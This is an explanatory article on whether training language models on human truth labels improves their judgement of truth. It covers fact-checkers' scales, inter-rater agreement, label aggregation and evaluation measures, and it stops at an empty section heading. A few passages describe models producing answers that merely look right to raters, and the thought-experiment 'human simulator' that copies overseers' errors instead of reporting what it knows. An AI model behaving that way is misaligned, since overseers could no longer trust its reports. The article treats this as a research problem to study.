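# Training language models on human truth labels to improve how they judge truth

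## A proposal to train models on text labelled for truth

A truth label shows how true a statement or an answer is. Fact-checkers have used such labels for years, from "true" through "half true" to "false". Developers can also use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Developers hope that a model trained on enough labelled statements will also judge new statements better.

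The idea has an unusually direct statement in Ad Fontes Media's *AI Struggles to Detect False Information*, an undated essay by the company's founder, Vanessa Otero, a former patent attorney. Ad Fontes Media rates news sources for reliability and political bias. Otero wrote when Google had only just announced its chatbot Bard and a train derailment in Ohio was fresh news, which puts the essay in early 2023. She argued that models have trouble telling true from false partly because hardly any text comes with a label for how true it is. Her remedy was supervised learning, which means training on examples that people have already paired with the right output. The proposal contains three claims that researchers can test separately:

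- Supervised learning on large datasets of truth labels would significantly improve how well models tell true from false.
- It would probably take "a few million labeled sentences and paragraphs in each language and region".
- Keeping accuracy high would then require people to go on labelling new information as it appears.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A few thousand labels might be enough to help a great deal, or labels might help for a month and then become outdated. Otero offered no experiment to support any of the claims. She based the figure of a few million on a comparison with self-driving cars, where she thought millions of labelled examples might bring a system to 97 to 99 per cent of human accuracy but never to perfection.

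### Why Otero expected labelling to be hard

Otero sees truth as a matter of degree. Few sentences are as settled as "George Washington was the first President of the United States", and much of the news consists of arguments, opinions and predictions. Her company therefore uses graded truth labels, which run from 1 (true) to 5 (false) for single statements. One of her examples is the claim that the earth's climate is getting warmer because of human activity, which she guessed 57 per cent of people in the United States believe. A labeller who goes by agreement among the general public would mark it 3, uncertain, and a model trained on that label would learn something about public opinion. A labeller who goes by agreement among climate scientists would mark it 1. The two labellers may agree about the climate and differ only on whose agreement counts. Otero chose 1 because she treats the matter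 as a question of science.

She also argued that what people accept as true changes, so each label reflects what was accepted when it was made. Misinformation is usually about new or disputed matters, such as a voting-machine error in a Michigan county while the facts are still coming in, rather than settled facts such as who was the first US president. The people best placed to know differ from one event to the next (the county clerk's office in one case, a hospital's medical staff in another), and labellers have to find them each time. A model whose training data ends before the event has no information with which to judge claims about it.

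These are good reasons to expect that labelling would never be finished, but they also cast some doubt on the claim that labels would bring a large improvement. If labels expire and the most important falsehoods are about recent events, a large stock of old labels may do little against those falsehoods unless the model learns something from the labels that carries over to new cases.

Otero had experience of labelling news and a commercial interest in it. When she wrote, her company had about 45,000 labelled articles and episodes, each rated by at least three people with left, right and centre political leanings, and she called this the largest such dataset. The company sells access to its data, according to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*. Its labels apply to whole articles and episodes, whereas her proposal calls for labelled sentences and paragraphs. Labelled claims were less scarce than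 she suggested. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets* (2024) brings 36 datasets of claims under a single labelling scheme.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word at each point in an enormous collection of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word or piece that actually came next. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text $x$ from the collection.

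That formula has no term for truth. The same collection contains texts that assert that human activity warms the climate and texts that deny it. To predict text well, a model must be able to predict the assertion after the opening lines of a scientific assessment and the denial after those of a blog post that mocks climate science. For this reason, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) warned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their misconceptions. They also pointed out that because truth is useful for many tasks, training can give a model internal representations related to it. Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for tracking the truth only as far as this helps it predict the text.

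Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to false output even when the training text contains no errors, so cleaning the text would not solve the problem. Their clearest example is birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The climate claim is different because text about it is plentiful, and the risk is that the model repeats errors people have written.

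The simplest form of Otero's proposal uses fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The training procedure can stay much the same while the examples change. A developer might show the model the climate claim followed by the label 1, and adjust the parameters so that "1" becomes more probable in that position. After many such pairs, the model will also label statements that no person has marked.

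Public chatbots have already had a good deal of training after pretraining, mostly for other purposes. Otero described how OpenAI had people rank ChatGPT's responses by how human they sounded. Kalai and colleagues note that such training removes some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But where raters cannot detect an error, the model may learn to produce text that merely looks right to them.

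Zero-shot use means giving a model instructions for a task but no labelled examples or training on it. Anyone who types the climate claim into a chatbot and asks whether it is true is using the model zero-shot. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares zero-shot models with fine-tuned ones on a related task, sorting Reddit comments about false claims. It tested seven models zero-shot and two much smaller ones that were first trained on a few hundred labelled examples per topic.

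### Knowing, reporting and copying

If a model calls the climate claim uncertain before fine-tuning and true afterwards, at least three changes could explain the new answer. The model may have gained knowledge it lacked, become better at reporting knowledge it already had, or learned which verdict its labellers tend to give.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge by a model's behaviour rather than by assumptions about its inner workings. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, which varied the wording and the direction of asking. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first show but be unable to name the band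 that played its first show at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them, and even with it they failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent. The models did much better on reversed questions in multiple-choice form, so they can often recognise a correct answer that they cannot produce.

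Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a similar gap with a different method. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. They compared methods that used only the probabilities the model assigns to words with a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The classifier ranked answers better in all three models tested, by a relative average of 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for a Llama model to 57 per cent for a Gemma model. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

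Both studies concern settled, encyclopaedic facts. Truth labels can add little knowledge of such facts to a leading model, so any gain would have to come mostly from better reporting of the knowledge it already has. Better reporting can't help with news from after the training cutoff, because the model has no knowledge of it. A label on one new claim could teach the model about that claim, but it would not help the model judge claims about an unrelated event the next day.

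Copying is the hardest of the three to detect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary vault. Human overseers judge from camera footage whether a diamond is still inside, and a system is trained on their answers. The system might become a "direct translator", which puts its own information into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person looking at the footage would conclude. The two give identical answers as long as the overseers are right, so training can't distinguish between them. When the overseers make mistakes, the simulator scores better in training because it reproduces those mistakes. This is a thought experiment and does not show which kind of system training produces in practice.

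The climate claim raises the same problem as the vault example. If the labellers defer to climate scientists, a model that reports the evidence and a model that imitates labellers both answer 1. If the labellers follow public opinion, the dataset treats 3 as the correct label, and training penalises the model that reports the evidence.

The published test of Ad Fontes Media's own system measures how closely it matches the company's analysts, which is different from how well it judges truth. In August 2023 the company announced a model trained on about 70,000 items that its analysts had rated. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, updated July 2026) reports that the system's scores differ from the analysts' by about four points on average, on a reliability scale from 0 to 64. The analysts themselves vary by about three points, so the system imitates them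 closely. But if all the analysts shared an error, a system that repeated it would score better on this test. The ratings also apply to whole articles and cover more than truth. In *Ad Fontes Media Debuts AI Technology to Rate News Sources*, Otero wrote that AI alone was not accurate enough.

### Judging truth and writing truthfully

Otero's essay begins with a failure of writing, ChatGPT's claim that elephants lay the largest eggs of any mammal, and ends with a call for better systems to detect false content, which depends on a different ability, judging. A judge only has to give one verdict on the climate claim, while a writer explaining why the climate is warming has to choose every statement and avoid all the plausible false ones.

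Kalai and colleagues gave this difference a mathematical form. They turned a pretrained model into a judge by calling a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then imagined testing that judge on an even mixture of valid texts and random errors, and proved that

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, and err$_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of texts that it misjudges. $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors. This ratio is tiny for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the threshold and is normally small after pretraining. Ignoring the two small terms, a model that misjudges 10 per cent of texts will write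 falsehoods at least 20 per cent of the time.

The inequality implies that a model that judges truth poorly must also write poorly, but not that a model that judges truth well will write well. When Gekhman and colleagues had a model produce many answers and used their trained classifier to choose among them, accuracy rose by 12 per cent in relative terms over the model's default answer. It could in principle have risen by a further 40 per cent, but the model never produced the correct answers for the classifier to choose. Truth labels most directly train a model to judge truth, so training on them may leave much of a chatbot's false writing in place.

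### What models do without this training

Training on truth labels would have to improve on models' zero-shot performance, which varies a good deal with the task. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) includes a test of seven commercial models on claims from social-media posts, with reasoning switched off or set low. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and on false claims, ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where guessing would score 0.5. The weakest two models labelled more than two thirds of the true claims false. GPT-5.4 mini also leaned towards calling claims false in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). It caught 92 per cent of the claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but recognised only 52 per cent of the true and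 mostly true ones. The full-sized GPT-5.4 separated the two groups better. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models judged 1,000 claims submitted by users and often disagreed with one another.

Results are much better when the model receives evidence to check a claim against. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system of several models that reached 96.2 per cent on pairs of scientific claims once it included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, although part of that score comes from engineering around the models. In *LiveFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 83 per cent of 1,390 false news claims as fake when the supplied evidence contradicted them. It missed another 16.55 per cent through caution and only 0.22 per cent through hallucination, so the problem seems to be more one of reporting than of knowledge.

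Tests of AI systems on new falsehoods, the kind Otero worried about most, have had mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models repeated the misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published its correction.

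## How people's judgements become truth labels

Many of the truth labels that researchers use to train and test models come from PolitiFact, which began in 2007. Its journalists choose a claim, gather evidence, rate the claim on a six-point scale, combine the views of several editors and publish a verdict. Other labellers follow similar steps but make different choices, so the same label can mean different things in different datasets.

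### Choosing a claim and gathering evidence

Nobody can check everything that politicians say, so PolitiFact's staff have to choose. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), they ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, could mislead, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder whether it is true. They do not check opinions. They also give more attention to the party in power and to people who often make misleading statements, according to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*.

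Fact-checkers tend to select doubtful claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined *FACTors* (2025), a dataset of fact-checks from 39 organisations, and reports that only 8 per cent of the 115,952 claims with a verdict of true, partially true, false or misleading were rated true. Outlets also differ. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found that 29 per cent of Snopes's fact-checking articles rated a claim true or mostly true, compared with 11 per cent of PolitiFact's. Researchers then make their own selection. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, dropped social-media posts from their PolitiFact data because nearly all of them were false. Of the remaining 17,856 claims, 33 per cent were true or mostly true. A model trained on any of these collections may learn how often checked claims are false, which is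 a poor guide to how often claims in general are false.

PolitiFact's reporters gather evidence through on-the-record interviews, publish a list of their sources, and put the burden of proof on the speaker. During the 2012 presidential campaign, Senator Harry Reid said someone had told him that Mitt Romney had paid no taxes for ten years. Nieman Lab pointed out that nobody could know whether the accusation was true until someone produced evidence, but PolitiFact still gave Reid its lowest verdict. The verdict shows that Reid had not supported his claim, but a model trained on it would treat the claim as known to be false.

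A label also depends on its date, because PolitiFact judges a statement on the information available when the speaker made it. On 9 April 2021 Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated the same claim false. Both verdicts may have been reasonable at the time, but they seem to contradict each other in a dataset that leaves out the dates.

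### Scales for degrees of truth

PolitiFact calls its scale the Truth-O-Meter. Adair's definitions of the six verdicts come to this:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but with important details left out or taken out of context |
| Mostly False | Some truth in it, but critical facts ignored that would change the impression |
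| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019) describes how the staff arrive at a verdict. The reporter who researched the claim suggests a rating and agrees on one with an editor. Two more editors then join them to discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements before. The three editors then vote, and a rating needs two votes. Precedent helps keep verdicts consistent, although Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, warned that editors' judgement may shift gradually. Several fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) struggled to explain their exact reasoning, and one put it down to "instinct".

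The six verdicts form a single scale but measure several qualities. A statement can be rated below True because of what it omits, even if every word is accurate. Statements rated False and Pants on Fire are equally inaccurate and differ only in how ridiculous they are, so Sahitaj and colleagues merged the two ratings.

Ad Fontes Media rates single statements from 1 to 5 on one of two grounds. "Provability" is how easily people can prove a statement and how widely others accept the proof. "Certainty" applies to claims that are definitely true or false, but for which some facts are not yet available. Otero gave a 3 to the statement that we need to take action to reduce carbon emissions, which she considered partly a question of policy. A claim about a voting-machine error might also receive a 3 on election night, before anyone knows what happened. The voting-machine label should move towards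 1 or 5 as the facts come in, while the policy label may stay at 3 indefinitely. If a dataset stores only the number, a model can't learn whether a 3 was based on provability or certainty.

When Ad Fontes Media rates a whole article, three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, first score it separately. They then compare scores, discuss any differences and sometimes adjust their ratings. The company averages the three results, according to its own description, which the University of Northern Iowa quotes. If large differences remain, it sends the article to a second balanced panel. This makes it harder for one political outlook to decide the score, but all three analysts can still make the same mistake.

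### Four meanings of one number

Lee and colleagues describe a claim that members of Congress gave themselves a 21 per cent pay raise in 2022. Snopes rated it False and PolitiFact rated a similar version Mostly False. Both knew that members' salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact took into account a spending bill that had increased members' office budgets.

Suppose four labellers score this claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), each with a different idea of what the number means. The scores below are invented, but the reasoning follows the facts of the case.

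| What the number means | Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the claim that is accurate | Congress did vote for more money, but not for pay, so one part of two is right | 50 |
| Probability that the claim is true | Salaries have not changed since 2009, so there was almost certainly no raise | 1 |
| How misleading it is (100 = not at all) | Listeners would wrongly conclude that members had enriched themselves | 10 |
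| How much judges disagree | Three judges in ten accept the claim because of the office budgets and seven reject it | 30 |

The four labellers agree about what Congress did, but their scores would give very different training signals, and averaging them would produce a number with no clear meaning.

A score of 50 could describe a claim with one true part and one false part, a claim with too little evidence to judge, a literally true statement that badly misleads, or a clear statement on which the judges split evenly. PolitiFact's fact-checkers, for example, can be certain that a claim is half true. A developer who converts their verdict to 0.5 and treats it as a probability would train a model to express doubt that the fact-checkers did not have.

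### Measuring agreement between judges

Two judges who label claims true or false by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement. It compares the observed share of agreement, $p_o$, with the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two judges label 100 claims, each calls half of them true, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would say "true" for 25 per cent of the claims ($0.5 \times 0.5$) and both would say "false" for another 25 per cent, so $p_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is then $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$, which means the judges achieved 60 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

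The same raw agreement means much less when most claims are false. If each judge calls 90 of the 100 claims false, chance agreement rises to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Agreement on 80 claims now gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Some researchers instead use a "free-marginal" kappa, which ignores how often the judges use each label and sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. The two versions can give very different values for the same data. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) cites a common convention in which values from 0.21 to 0.40 show fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

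Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. On a graded scale that is a serious fault, since a judge who says Mostly True is much closer to one who says True than to one who says False. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost that grows with the distance between the labels:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed cost}}{\text{average cost expected by chance}}$$

Unlike ordinary kappa, weighted kappa depends on how far apart two judges' labels are. Suppose each step of difference on a five-step scale from True to False adds 0.25 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 1. If two judges use every label equally often and agree exactly on 60 per cent of claims, their ordinary kappa is 0.5. If they differ by one step on the other 40 per cent, the average penalty is 0.1, compared with 0.4 expected by chance, and weighted kappa is 0.75. If one says True and the other False on all of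 that 40 per cent, the average penalty is 0.4 and weighted kappa is zero. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, is also one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of judges and can take the size of their disagreements into account.

### How far professionals agree

Chloe Lim, a political scientist, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. She collected 1,178 checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*, and found 77 matching claims, according to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) in *Matching claims appendix for “‘Fact checking’ fact checkers*. The abstract of her working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a kappa of 0.52 for claims both outlets had rated. The published version,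 *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), found good agreement on outright falsehoods but much less on claims in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

Lee and colleagues studied a larger sample. They used software to match 749 Snopes claims from 2016 to 2022 with claims checked by PolitiFact. The two outlets gave the same rating to 521 of them (69.6 per cent). The researchers then examined the other 228 by hand:

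- In 98 cases, Snopes had used one of its more specific ratings, such as "miscaptioned" or "satire".
- In 59, the outlets had concentrated on different aspects of the claim, as with the congressional pay raise.
- In 57, the claims were similar but differed in a key detail.
- In 13, Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact had found it false.
- Only one case was a true contradiction, over how to read a sentence by the politician Ben Carson about voter fraud.

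Lee and colleagues concluded that agreement was high. That is a fair judgement of the fact-checkers, and the software probably understated their agreement, because only three quarters of the pairs it matched in a test on Lim's data were real matches. But a model is trained on the labels without the explanations, and about a quarter of the matched claims still had different labels even after the researchers reduced the ratings to real and fake.

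*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in ratings of Donald Trump's statements as president. PolitiFact's verdicts on 109 statements correlated moderately (0.45) with the *Post*'s ratings of one to four "Pinocchios", and most differences were of a single step. The outlets almost always agreed on whether a statement was true or false. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims. However, that database contained no true statements, so a statement could be missing because the *Post* had never assessed it. Fact-checkers seem to agree well on whether a claim is broadly true or false, but less well on the degree. This is a difficulty for Otero's proposal, which depends on degrees.

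Experts who label claims for research datasets also vary in how much they agree. Annotators for *TSVer* (2025), a set of 304 claims about figures that change over time, used statistical data to choose among four verdicts. They reached a free-marginal kappa of 0.77, which corresponds to agreement on about 83 per cent of labels. Experts who judged claims about the news for *NewsBench* (2026) reached an alpha of only 0.39. One of the claims was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most". Giving experts the same evidence does not always lead them to agree. In *Decide less, communicate more*, five medical experts judged five claims from the same research abstracts, and agreement stayed low after several rounds of changes to the task. Five claims are too few to show how often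 this happens in medicine.

### Crowd workers and magnitude estimation

Professionals take a long time to produce labels, so researchers have tried paying members of the public to do it. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), workers checked politicians' statements with a search engine that the researchers controlled. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports low agreement among such workers. Their ranking of statements also changed with the scale they used. Rankings of the same PolitiFact statements on different scales had a correlation of only about 0.4, where 1 would mean an identical order.

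*The Magnitude of Truth* (Soprano, Tapu and colleagues, 2025) tested magnitude estimation, in which workers rate each claim with any positive number they like instead of using a fixed scale. A worker who gives one claim 10 and another 20 considers the second twice as truthful. Psychologists devised the method to measure sensations such as loudness. It is debatable whether truth comes in degrees as loudness does, but with this method workers don't have to fit every claim into a few categories.

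The researchers chose 120 PolitiFact claims, 20 for each verdict, and recruited 200 workers in the United States. Workers first practised by estimating the lengths of three lines. Each then judged eight claims, including one plainly true and one plainly false claim as a check on quality. For every claim, they searched for evidence, selected a search result and entered a number. Ten workers judged each of the 120 claims. One worker's 50 might be another's 1,000, so the researchers converted each worker's numbers to a common range from 0 to 5:

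$$a_{\text{norm}} = 5 \cdot \frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

Here $a$ is the worker's number for a claim, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest numbers the worker gave. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier crowd that had judged the same claims on PolitiFact's six-step scale.

| Match with PolitiFact | Six steps, single worker | Six steps, combined | Own numbers, single worker | Own numbers, combined |
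|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verdict | 29% | 37% | 24% | 32% |
| Upper or lower half of the scale | 65% | 83% | 63% | 80% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Guessing would match the exact verdict 17 per cent of the time and the correct half of the scale 50 per cent. The crowds therefore did well at separating broadly true claims from broadly false ones, but poorly at matching PolitiFact's exact verdicts. Letting workers choose their own numbers did not clearly improve accuracy, but it showed that they saw little difference between Pants on Fire, False and Mostly False, or between Mostly True and True, so six verdicts may be more than a crowd can reliably use. With either method, using more than seven workers per claim hardly improved agreement with PolitiFact.

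### Combining several judgements

Combining judgements works in the crowd study because workers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, at least two will be right in $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$, or about 90 per cent, of cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than one judge.

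Other projects let one person or group decide the final label. In *The Truth, The Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, Hagag and Tsarfaty had two journalists independently judge each of the 1,021 statements by Israeli public figures in their dataset, and a third decide when the two disagreed. *NewsBench* left its final labels to its most senior group of experts. This gives every claim a single label, but the label may depend heavily on who made the final decision.

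A majority vote treats a careful judge and a careless one alike. Suppose that Anna is right 90 per cent of the time, while Ben and Carla are each right 60 per cent of the time. Anna calls a claim false and the other two call it true. If true and false claims are equally common and the judges err independently, the odds that the claim is false are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

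The claim is therefore 80 per cent likely to be false, although the majority called it true.

In practice, nobody knows the judges' accuracy in advance. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates it from the labels alone. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each claim. It compares each judge's labels with these answers to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of error, such as calling half-true claims false. It then recalculates the probable answer to every claim, giving more weight to judges who appear reliable, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. Soprano and colleagues used a simpler version of the idea, giving more weight to workers who agreed with others. This put 80 per cent of claims in the correct half of the scale, compared with 75 per cent for a plain average.

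Both methods infer a judge's reliability largely from agreement with other judges, so they can go wrong when most judges share a mistake. A lone expert who correctly rejects a popular myth would look unreliable, and their labels would get less weight. Developers can reduce this risk by including some claims with well-established answers and checking each judge's answers against them.

Averaging also discards information about how much the judges disagreed. On Ad Fontes Media's scale for single statements, three judges who all choose 3 have the same average as three who choose 1, 3 and 5. The first group agrees that the statement is uncertain or a matter of opinion, while the second disagrees about whether it is true. If judges discuss a statement before giving their final scores, even the individual ratings can hide this difference, unless the judges keep a record of their original scores.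 A developer who has those scores can train a model to predict the whole spread, such as 70 per cent "false" and 30 per cent "true", instead of a single answer. The spread also helps to show the highest score any model could reach on a test made from the same labels.

### Publishing a verdict and turning it into data

Some fact-checkers, such as Full Fact and the Italian organisation Pagella Politica, avoid the problem of scales by writing a verdict of a sentence or more instead of publishing a rating. A written verdict can state which part of a claim is wrong, so it suits the claim about the congressional pay raise much better than any single number. It is less convenient for training a classifier, because somebody has to convert it into a category first.

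Published verdicts can also change. PolitiFact adds a note when it corrects an error, and its editors vote again if the error is serious enough to affect the rating. PolitiFact's *Corrections and Updates* listed 705 checks in 2026, though many may have kept their original verdicts. A dataset copied before a verdict changes will still contain the old label.

Researchers often reduce the published scale to two classes, and PolitiFact's Half True rating has no natural place in either. Sahitaj and colleagues grouped their 3,534 Half True claims, a fifth of their data, with the true claims. Hagag and Tsarfaty did the same with the equivalent rating on their scale. Markowitz and colleagues instead grouped Half True with the false ratings, reasoning that such statements contain an element of deception. A model trained on Sahitaj and colleagues' two classes would therefore learn to accept Half True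 statements, which Markowitz and colleagues counted as deceptive.

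## What a test of improvement must compare

The simplest way to test Otero's first claim, that truth labels would significantly improve a model's judgement, is to ask a model to judge a set of claims, train it on labels for other claims, and then ask it to judge the first set again. Suppose its accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent. The labels may have improved its judgement, but the model may instead have become used to the answer format, learned that most checked claims are false, or got better at recalling verdicts that fact-checkers had already published. To find out, a developer has to compare the trained model with several alternatives.

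### Alternatives to training on human labels

| Alternative | What follows if it does as well as the trained model |
|---|---|
| Answering "false" every time | The score may reflect only the mix of claims in the test |
| The untrained model with a well-chosen prompt | Better instructions would have been enough |
| The untrained model with a few labelled examples in the prompt | A handful of labels would have been enough |
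| The untrained model with web search | The model mainly lacked evidence |
| The same model trained on shuffled labels | The gain did not depend on the labels being right |
| The same model trained on model-made labels | People did not need to do the labelling |

Even a baseline that gives the same answer every time can be hard to beat. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checkers have examined, and notes that answering "refuted" every time would score 66 per cent on them.

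In the shuffled-label test, the developer trains the model on the same claims and labels but pairs them at random. Such training could still raise the model's scores, as random rewards have done in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards some of a model's answers and makes similar answers more likely. Rewarding correct answers raised the score of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points on a maths test, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points. Random rewards did little for two other families of models, and researchers still disagree about why they worked for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete more than half of them from the first 60 per cent of the text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random rewards helped little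 when the training prompts were also random and gave no hint of the task, so the prompts may bring out abilities that a model already has. Fine-tuning on truth labels is a different kind of training, but a developer who skips the shuffled-label test could still credit the labels with a gain they did not cause.

Chance also affects each training run. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained each fine-tuned model three times from different random starting points. On one dataset, a model's scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the three runs. A single run could therefore show a gain that is only luck, or fail to show a real one.

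### Five measures on ten invented claims

Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on the measure. Suppose two of ten claims are true, and a model gives the following probabilities that each is true. A probability above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "true".

| Claims | Correct label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | True | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, D, E | False | 0.6 | 0.2 |
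| F, G, H, I, J | False | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Researchers commonly use five measures:

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It rises from 70 to 80 per cent.
- Macro F1 gives each label equal weight, however rare it is. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, recall $R$ is the share of claims with that label that the model finds, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro F1 is the average over the labels. It falls from 0.67 to 0.44, because the trained model finds no true claims.
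- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It falls from 0.81 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.
- Expected calibration error groups claims with similar probabilities and compares the average probability in each group with the share of claims that are true. Before training, the model gave 0.6 to five claims, of which 40 per cent were true, and 0.1 to five claims, of which none were. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and their average is 0.15. After training, the model gives 0.2 to every claim and 20 per cent are true, so the error falls to zero.
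- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$. Lower is better. It gets slightly worse, rising from 0.145 to 0.16.

The trained model has better accuracy and perfect calibration, but it has learned only that one claim in five is true. It could have learned the same thing from shuffled labels, because shuffling doesn't change the proportion of true labels.

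Conversely, a model that gave both true claims a probability of 0.9 and all eight false ones 0.7 would have a perfect AUROC but an accuracy of 20 per cent. The developer could fix this by raising the threshold for "true" to 0.8, but no threshold can separate true claims from false ones if a model gives every claim the same probability. AUROC is therefore the best single guide to whether training has taught a model to tell true claims from false ones. Anyone who relies on the stated probabilities also needs them to be well calibrated.

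A test must also count the claims that a model declines to judge. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested several models released in 2024 or earlier on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate on the claims it answered, at 73 per cent, but it declined to classify 43 per cent of the claims, so it correctly judged only about 42 per cent of the total. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right on 63 per cent of the claims it answered and declined only 10 per cent, so it correctly judged about 56 per cent of the total.

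### Near misses on a graded scale

Accuracy, like ordinary kappa, gives no credit for a near miss. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, instead used a measure of closeness:

$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{|s - t|}{D}$$

Here $s$ is the model's verdict as a number, $t$ is the correct verdict and $D$ is the largest possible distance between two verdicts. If PolitiFact's six verdicts are one step apart, $D$ is 5, and a model that misses by one step scores 0.8.

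A model can score well on closeness by always choosing the middle of the scale. If the six verdicts are equally common, answering Half True every time misses by an average of 1.5 steps and scores 0.70. Liu tested two models from 2024 on 200 PolitiFact claims for each verdict. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.71 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.76, so Llama may have done hardly better than a constant answer. Weighted kappa avoids this problem because it scores any constant answer zero.

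### How much the wording of a prompt matters

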